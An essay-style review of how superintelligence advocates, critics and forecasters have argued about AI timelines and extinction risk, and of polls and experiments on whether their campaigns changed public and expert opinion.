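Paul Allen had entered the argument himself three years earlier, when he and Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but pointed out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It describes past progress and could stop holding. Human-level AI also needs software, and they thought that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think.

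Allen and Greaves argued that efforts to understand a natural system such as the brain run into a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about the system, the more special cases and specialized theories they need, so each further step is harder. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain could not be as intricate as they claimed, because the instructions for building it must fit in the genome. He put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes and attributed roughly half of that to the brain, so he concluded that its billions of connections must come from repeated patterns. He added that software improves too, and cited a government advisory report on one kind of optimization problem, where better algorithms had contributed more to progress than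 faster machines over fifteen years.

The genome argument limits how complicated the starting design can be. It doesn't show how long people will need to work the design out, because a short program can do things that take decades to understand. But Allen and Greaves based their own forecast on the same assumption as Kurzweil, that engineers would need to understand cognition first. Since 2011, neural networks have written essays and passed examinations without anybody having a theory of how people do either. This progress has weakened the complexity brake as a reason for expecting AI late.

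In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted remark on the sceptical side. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was assuming that the danger was remote and that people could deal with it later. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without any thought of what people would breathe there. Russell was arguing for preparation and did not dispute Ng's view of the timing. Ng offered no argument for that view beyond his standing as an expert.

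In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He set out Bostrom's premises fairly and then disputed them. He argued that high intelligence does not automatically give control over creatures or matter. His examples were that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier and that the Australian army once lost a campaign against emus. He also doubted that a mind could improve itself by thought alone, since human minds need years of contact with other people to develop.

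In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski argued that the idea encourages grandiosity in its believers, lets wealthy programmers cast themselves as saviours of the world, and distracts them from harm that their products already do, such as surveillance. He recommended judging an idea partly by its effect on the people who hold it. This is reasonable when an outsider can't assess the arguments, but it counts equally against true beliefs with unpleasant followers. Like Bostrom, he gave no date.

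In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks listed common forecasting mistakes, several of which bear directly on dates. People see a machine perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do that task. They use words like "learning" for both machines and children, as though the two did the same thing. They also extend exponential curves without asking what would end them. Brooks gave the example of the iPod, whose storage at a price of $400 roughly doubled each year from 2002 to 2007, reaching 160 gigabytes. Ten more years of doubling would have produced about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Manufacturers could have kept adding storage, but customers had no use for it.

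On New Year's Day 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Few advocates on either side had risked being proved wrong in this way. He expected no robot to seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none to have a six-year-old's understanding of itself and other people in his lifetime.

| Who | Date claimed | What the date rested on |
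|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Growth of computer hardware |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | None; a target of 2010 | Fear that nanotechnology would come first |
| Joy, 2000 | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Hardware, and the claims of Kurzweil and Moravec |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Price of computing, plus models of the brain |
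| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Not this century | Difficulty of understanding cognition |
| Bostrom, 2014 | None; "somewhat likely" this century | Surveys, which he thought too confident |
| Hawking, 2014 | None | |
| Musk, 2014 | Something seriously dangerous within five to ten years | Contact with AI companies |
| Urban, 2015 | Superintelligence around 2060 | Müller and Bostrom's survey |
| Ng, 2015 | None; far off | Own judgement |
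| Brooks, 2018 | No dog-like robot before 2048 | Experience of building robots |

Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil all extrapolated from computer hardware, so their forecasts should count as closer to one argument than three. The campaign that won over scientists in 2014 and 2015 mostly avoided dates for superintelligence, but Urban and Musk gave them.

### How scholars have read the movement

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied Moravec, Kurzweil and other popular writers on robots. He found that their books share a structure with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a present of frustratingly limited bodies and minds, a coming break in history, and a new world in which the faithful receive perfected bodies. Geraci also argued that such stories bring prestige and research money to the people who tell them. His account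 fits Kurzweil, who promises near-immortality, much better than it fits Bostrom or Yudkowsky, in whose stories everyone is expected to die.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field produces and certifies its knowledge. It describes overlapping groups, drawn largely from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, whose members meet on web forums, take career advice from the same organizations, compete for the same prizes and cite one another's forecasts. In such a setting, moral commitment and claims of fact reinforce each other. Someone joins out of concern about AI, learns the community's estimates, and becomes an expert whose estimates newcomers learn.

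This criticism applies strongly to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, and weakly to the AI Impacts surveys, since most of the people invited to those have no such ties.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) make a harsher case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven related movements, including transhumanism (the wish to improve human beings through technology), singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to create a superior kind of being to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both serve to justify a race to build AGI. They also object that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to test or make safe, and want engineers to build systems with a stated purpose instead.

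Defenders answer that the history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2007 LessWrong post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, writing that it doesn't become dark outside because a fool says the sun is shining. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to earlier versions of the argument, complained that it lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything and makes them look like a conspiracy. For example, Kurzweil wants to merge with machines, while MIRI wants nobody to build those machines. Hinton and Russell came to their worries through careers in AI.

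These replies are fair about whether the claims are true, but they do less to explain why a particular claim spread, which is what Geraci and Ahmed were studying. Gebru and Torres's complaint about definitions also still holds, because forecasters' tests for AGI differ widely.

### Later campaigns

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, advocates addressed governments and the general public far more directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement while racing to build the technology. Neither the letter nor the statement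 gave a date for superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the outcome is easy to predict but the timing is hard. A year later Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, published a series of posts accusing his former employers of risking human extinction. Klainerman says the posts drew more than 170 million views within days.

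## Did advocacy change what the public thinks?

Coxon's posts reached a very large audience, but view counts don't measure whether any reader changed their mind. Pollsters would have to ask the public the same question before and after a campaign to find that out. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polls from North America and Europe and found few good studies that track opinion this way, so most of the evidence is indirect.

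### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion, because no other record of what a general audience read about AI goes back as far. They collected all of its articles from 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and extracted the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated how much it was about AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

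Coverage of AI shrank after funding and interest in the field collapsed in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to climb steeply in late 2009. By 2016 the share of *Times* articles discussing AI was more than four times the 2009 share, according to Fast's own summary on HackerNoon, *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but fear of losing control became more common. The share of AI articles in which it appeared was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s.

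That last trend is based on only 231 paragraphs in which the workers found the fear over thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it as expressing the fear. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that fear. Requiring two readers to agree removed those errors but missed 41% of the real cases. They also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where talk of losing control followed a similar path. Reddit users don't represent the general public, but the trend was at least not limited to one newspaper.

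Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the 2009 rise is unclear. The rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists who debated whether to limit AI research. Horvitz co-chaired the panel that met. Bostrom's book and the warnings by Musk and Hawking came five years later, so they can't have started the rise. They may have kept it going, and one of the 2015 articles that Fast and Horvitz quote mentions both Musk and Hawking.

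In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) analysed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that talk of risk from AI came to mean mostly existential risk after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed this shift to experts' public statements, since no actual disaster had prompted it. The timing fits, because Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings in that quarter. However, Neri and Cozman did not trace how the idea spread from one user to another. The shift in topic also does not show that beliefs changed, since people also repeat warnings to mock them.

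### Fear of extinction in the polls

Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans in April 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence. In 2015, a few months after the warnings and the Puerto Rico letter, 44% were at least somewhat worried and 55% were not. By 2023 the proportions had swapped, with 55% worried. The change is much larger than sampling error would produce. Over the same years, the share who thought thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy barely moved, from 72% to 73%.

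Most people were unworried in 2015, soon after the previous year's warnings, which suggests that the warnings had not alarmed most of the country. But Monmouth had not asked the question before the warnings, when even fewer people may have been worried. An older poll asked a vaguer question. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports found that 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 20% expected more good than harm, according to Monmouth University. In January 2023 the figures were 41% and 9%, according to a list of polls kept by AI Impacts. The share expecting more good than harm had fallen by more than half over 36 years, while the share expecting more harm had hardly changed.

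Later polls on extinction produced different results because their wording differed. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI threatened humanity, Business Insider reported. Opinion is unlikely to have moved fifteen points in a few weeks, and people can agree that something is a threat without feeling concerned about it.

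The same problem affects claims about September 2026, when Coxon and Hubinger published their warnings. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that these raised the poll numbers, citing a Yahoo/YouGov survey from October 2025 and a Politico/Public First survey taken days after the warnings.

| Poll of US adults | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
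| Monmouth | April 2015 | Worried that AI could one day threaten human existence | 44% |
| Monmouth | January 2023 | The same | 55% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 61% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |

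The last two rows measure different things, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still think it unlikely. Only 37% of the September sample called the risk "significant" or "almost certain". The warnings may well have frightened people, but we can't tell that from these two polls.

The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. SmarterArticles describes a steady rise from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026, but nearly all of it came in those eight months. The same period included the first wave of ChatGPT users, the letter asking for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the timing alone can't separate the effects of the product from those of the campaigns. But University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found mixed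 views of AI's risks and benefits, much as its 2022 survey had.

People who report a fear of extinction may not think about it much. Dreksler and colleagues note that AI tends to rank low when pollsters list it with other dangers. In early 2023, 28% of Americans and 20% of Britons saw a real risk that AI would cause a breakdown of civilization within fifty years, the lowest figure for any risk on the list. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that most people don't think much about the subject, and that on some questions about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure". A February 2026 march in London, which its organizers called the largest AI safety protest yet, drew about 300 people, according to SmarterArticles.

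### Public dates for human-level machines

Campaigners might also have persuaded people that advanced AI is close. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. *High-level machine intelligence*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by the method that Grace and colleagues had used on researchers in 2016. The public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

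Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the researchers' stricter definition explained a gap of 35 years. They pointed to a 2017 pilot survey that had also produced early dates, and said that it had used the researchers' definition. But the wording they print for the pilot describes machines that match "the average human", which is a far weaker test than the researchers'. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out the definition as a cause of the gap.

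The answer format, on the other hand, probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Zhang and Dafoe asked everyone about fixed years, a format that drew later dates from researchers, but only about half of the researchers were asked that way. Some of the public may also have answered near 50% because they had no idea. The median answer for 2028 was 50% even among the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering.

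Advocates probably weren't the source of these dates. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, had predicted 2029, and Bostrom had refused to name a year. The typical respondent in 2018 expected human-level machines about as soon as the boldest published forecaster did, but most people had probably never read either man. Walsh's lay readers had also given earlier dates than his experts, though not as early as these.

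The public's forecasts then changed little during a period of intense publicity. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports Public First polls in which 56% of Americans in 2023, and 55% in May 2024, expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Between the two polls, awareness of ChatGPT nearly doubled, and the share who had used it several times rose from 20% to 35%. The 2024 sample's forecasts were no earlier overall, even though about half said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

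Some of these dates probably reflect very little thought. In Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, human-level AI in five and superintelligence also in five. Artificial general intelligence and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing, and superintelligence would be much harder to build than either.

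### Why experts now seem to expect more than the public

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, by contrast, the public expected slower progress than the experts did on long software tasks. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040. Its average on the institute's ten-point scale rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, well below the experts' average. In a German study of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI, described in PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the experts also rated the developments they were shown as more likely than the public did.

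| Date of the forecasts | What was forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (experts) and 2018 (public) | Human-level machines, on different definitions | 50% year of 2026 | 50% year of 2061 |
| 2017, Walsh | Machines that can do most professions | 50% year of 2039 | 50% year of 2061 |
| 2024 | Human-level machines, on different definitions | 55% of people expect them by the end of the 2030s | 50% year of 2042 |
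| 2026 | Software tasks of eight hours, done 80% of the time | Median year of 2037 | Median year of 2030 |

Much of the reversal comes from experts changing their minds. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' date for human-level machines moved nearly twenty years earlier, close to the public's. The final row also differs from the others because the panel had to extrapolate a trend rather than imagine a clever machine, as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did. The public nearly agreed with the experts about the end of 2026, but it then expected fewer than one and a half further doublings of task length to take more than ten years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to underestimate exponential growth among the reasons that warnings about AI fail to persuade, and the panel's answers look like an example of that tendency.

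The panel's public may not resemble the wider population either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring round, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked a similar question of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 authors of AI publications, and it published the results in a report that includes *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025). Almost the same share of experts, 56%, gave a positive answer, but only 17% of the public did. Different answer options may explain part of the gap between the two public figures. People who answer forecasting questions every month may also think better of AI than other people do.

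Pew's survey covers hopes and fears, not when AGI will arrive. The institute's summary gives AGI dates for experts and superforecasters but not for the public. It is therefore unclear whether the public now expects human-level machines later than experts do, though the public clearly expects less good from those machines than experts do.

### What happens when people read a warning

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by randomly choosing who sees it. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity. The message did not change those respondents' policy preferences, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

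For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three larger experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through an online panel. In three groups, each participant read five headlines with opening paragraphs, about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in one style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI might do.

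Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a step. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the increase on the ten-point scale could easily have been due to chance.

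Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, as many critics claim. One result from their second study fits that claim. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop, and participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the first study, catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.

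The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make readers forget about bias or job losses. They can't show whether years of talk about extinction have changed what governments and foundations pay for. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have drawn attention away from documented harms.

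The experiments also show little about how long the effect lasts, since participants gave their ratings straight after reading. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, and many of them had presumably taken in the message already, so the comparison understates the effect of the whole campaign. Hoes and Gilardi compared groups and did not measure anyone before and after. Nobody seems to have taken before-and-after measurements of readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Urban's essay, the two works most likely to have changed how readers saw the subject.

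Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is a poor theme. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy or policy organizations, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. Trippenbach's employer, the Seismic Foundation, runs campaigns and so has a stake in which message works, but the finding counts against its allies' approach.

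### Warnings, films and chatbots

Film is the oldest rival explanation. Researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* traced the dominant stories about AI to Hollywood and science fiction, though one also mentioned the vivid scenarios in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books. Fast and Horvitz included film in their measurements by giving "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples of losing control. *Ex Machina* opened early in 2015, within months of the warnings by Musk and Hawking, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects on that year's coverage. Film explains less over a longer period, because Skynet dates from 1984 and the *Times* linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, long before coverage of AI took off.

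Attitudes to machines were also worsening before the warnings. In the European Union, the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in late 2014, with declines in every member state except Malta, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. The University of Würzburg reports that scepticism kept growing until 2017. Musk and Hawking could have had little influence on the decline up to 2014, since most of those two years had passed before either spoke. However, these polls are about robots at work and at home, and most people who dislike them are not thinking of superintelligence.

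*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction created the excitement about AI. It argues that ChatGPT came first and brought interest and investment, which then made people worry about where the technology was heading. The Monmouth polls partly support this. The first followed the warnings of 2014 and 2015, and the second preceded the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, so the eleven-point rise falls between the two big campaigns. By the second poll, ChatGPT was two months old and 60% of respondents had heard of it or something similar.

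A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't obviously suggest that AI could destroy humanity. If people had been reacting only to the product, worry about jobs should have risen first, but it didn't rise at all. By 2023, people could have come across the idea that AI might destroy us in films, in the news or from the advocates themselves. Most likely, visible progress made this existing story believable. Advocates had helped to spread it, as had screenwriters, who had been telling it for longer.

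The public's views on timing have changed much less, so advocacy has less to explain. In 2018 the public already expected human-level machines very soon, and its answers barely moved during the campaigns of 2023. In the May 2024 poll, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence.

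## Did advocacy change what experts think?

Researchers' forecasts changed much more than the public's. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving went from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months. The heads of leading companies also now discuss superintelligence openly, which very few researchers did in 2000. Most people who try to explain this change credit the advocates, blame them, or think they had little effect.

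### Three accounts

Many advocates believe they pointed out a truth the profession was neglecting. They think the arguments of Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were sound all along, and that researchers who read them tended to become concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) similarly suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

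Critics such as Gebru and Torres think money and organization manufactured the concern. In their account, a few rich donors paid for institutes, fellowships and prizes, and the people they funded cited one another until a fringe belief looked like expert opinion. In October 2023, Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software.

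Others think that researchers changed their forecasts because they saw machines do things they had expected to take decades, and that they would have changed them even if nobody had written a book or an open letter.

If advocates changed experts' minds, opinion should have shifted when the campaigns ran, and most among researchers who had met the campaigners or read their work. If AI progress changed their minds, opinion should have shifted when AI systems surprised people, even among researchers who had never heard of advocates such as Nick Bostrom. Evidence about timing and exposure can therefore help separate the effects of advocacy and progress, but it can't show whether advocates persuaded experts with good arguments or with money, because both would leave the same pattern.

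### The panel of 2008 and 2009

The profession's first organized response was to doubt the advocates. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's terms of reference, in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, mention "anxieties about AI" among both the public and scientists. AAAI also asked the panel to consider the timing of possible successes, including machines that surpass human intelligence.

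Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against worrying about superintelligence. After several months of email and phone calls, most members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California site where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They associated the utopian version of these ideas with Kurzweil and the frightening version with novels and films. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also saw value in research on ways to check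 how complex systems will behave. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

The advocates had changed what the profession discussed but not what it believed. Some panelists thought the study was taking place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example. Kurzweil had helped bring about months of discussion among leading researchers, who then mostly rejected his claims.

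Horvitz and Selman did not publish a date, a vote or the reasoning behind the scepticism, but they contrasted their situation with that of the biologists in 1975, who were responding to sudden developments. They wrote that progress in AI had been "relatively graceful" and that AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress may have been a large part of why the panel was calm. If so, its members had good reason to reconsider once progress sped up.

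The *New York Times* covered the study in July 2009, before the interim report appeared. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the article as "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", a headline that suggested the opposite of what the panel found. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces that long-running review of AI and its effects back to the panel.

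### What researchers name as the cause

Several prominent people have said publicly what influenced their views. Those who believed in superintelligence early tend to cite writers, while the best-known converts of 2023 were influenced by AI systems.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is the clearest case of an expert who got his forecast partly from an advocate. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making it increasingly worthwhile to find algorithms that could use them. By about 2010 he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same date in 2023. Kurzweil's date is 2029. The two forecasts rest on much of the same argument, so they are not fully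 independent expert opinions.

Stuart Russell took up the subject before Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000. The 1995 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, which became the standard introduction to AI, had a section asking what would happen if the field succeeded. The 2009 edition cites Yudkowsky on how to make AI friendly, so Russell had read the advocates by then. But in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he rests his concern on a flaw in how the field defines success. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and a sufficiently capable machine will pursue that objective even if they specified it wrongly. Russell is one of the most worried people in the profession, even though he put superhuman AI perhaps eighty years away and called that more conservative than the typical researcher's forecast.

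Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The claim about DeepMind is plausible, because its founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. Altman was probably also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. He did not say that Yudkowsky had changed anyone's view of when AGI would arrive.

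When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. In interviews that spring, he said large language models had changed his view of how computers compare with brains. GPT-4 knew far more than any person, although it probably had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Many copies of such a model could also learn from different data and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

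Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, gave similar evidence to a US Senate committee that July. He had previously thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but recent systems, including ChatGPT, had led him to think it could come within two decades and possibly within a few years.

These statements are useful but imperfect evidence about causes. People often don't know why they changed their minds, and a scientist would probably rather credit evidence than a campaign. Legg and Altman were also telling their companies' origin stories. Hinton and Bengio knew the advocates' arguments well before 2023, and both had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter. Without those arguments, they might have drawn milder conclusions from the same chatbots. Still, both said their dates changed after they saw new systems, and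 neither said a new argument had persuaded him.

### What researchers like to read

A few studies have examined ordinary researchers. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them about the future of AI, presented the standard arguments for catastrophic risk and recorded their objections. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have reported a change after half a year of ordinary news alone. A "lasting effect" could also range from a new career to a slightly better understanding of concerns about AI risk, and the interviews were mainly about risk rather than when superintelligence will arrive.

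In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) ran a small pilot to see which introductions to AI safety would appeal to machine-learning researchers. They picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 28 took part. The participants read or watched several introductions and rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

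Participants preferred technical pieces that machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues. They liked a series of blog posts by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt most, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Work by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, which is popular among effective altruists, ranked last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

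Readers of the post noticed that Gates and Burns had not measured whether anyone changed their mind. Steinhardt's series mostly argues that larger AI systems will behave in unexpected new ways, and it discusses risk only in part of its last post. Researchers may have liked it best because they had to accept the least to agree with it. Another reader suspected that the writers' standing mattered, and suggested swapping the names on the pieces to find out. Gates agreed that status seemed important. Advocates can therefore use the ranking only to predict which pieces researchers will receive politely, and even that is uncertain with 28 readers.

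One commenter was alarmed by a suggestion that advocates could ease researchers towards their conclusion by starting with uncontroversial points. The commenter thought people should choose arguments because they are true, since a technique for making arguments convincing works equally well for false ones. The person who suggested this replied that advocates should still say only true things, and that they would welcome the same treatment from the other side.

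### Familiarity and concern

Field tested the idea that sceptics simply haven't read the literature. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements drawn from objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

Among respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the claim that machines with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. For the alignment problem, the general task of getting AI to do what people want, the figure was 33%. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

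Respondents who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more concerned. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. A larger difference rests on only about 25 people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of these, 15% (three or four people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

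Reading about AI risk could make people concerned, or concerned people could be more likely to read about it. Safety researchers are both concerned and well read on AI risk, since knowing its terms is part of their job. Most of those in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Field's averages for this group are consistent with only seven people, but their answers were extreme. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about 1.9 on average, while academics rated it 3.2.

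Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about AGI changes people's views. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, then asked about the nine statements again. The readings were an extract from Bill Joy's 2000 warning, a piece by Russell, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (an essay predicting AGI within a few years), and a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect.

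The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly one full step on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller changes easier to detect, but few articles shift anyone's opinion by a full step in five minutes. The experiment does show that no reading, including the one Joy wrote for a mass audience, had a large effect.

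Some readings may even have backfired. One respondent objected that an argument from rapid improvements in computing, apparently Aschenbrenner's, resembled the extrapolations from chips to brains made by Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of early dates. Kurzweil's advocacy had made the newer argument easier for this researcher to dismiss.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament had much longer to persuade one another (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the study is better evidence about skilled forecasters than about AI researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the participants who were concerned about AI risk.

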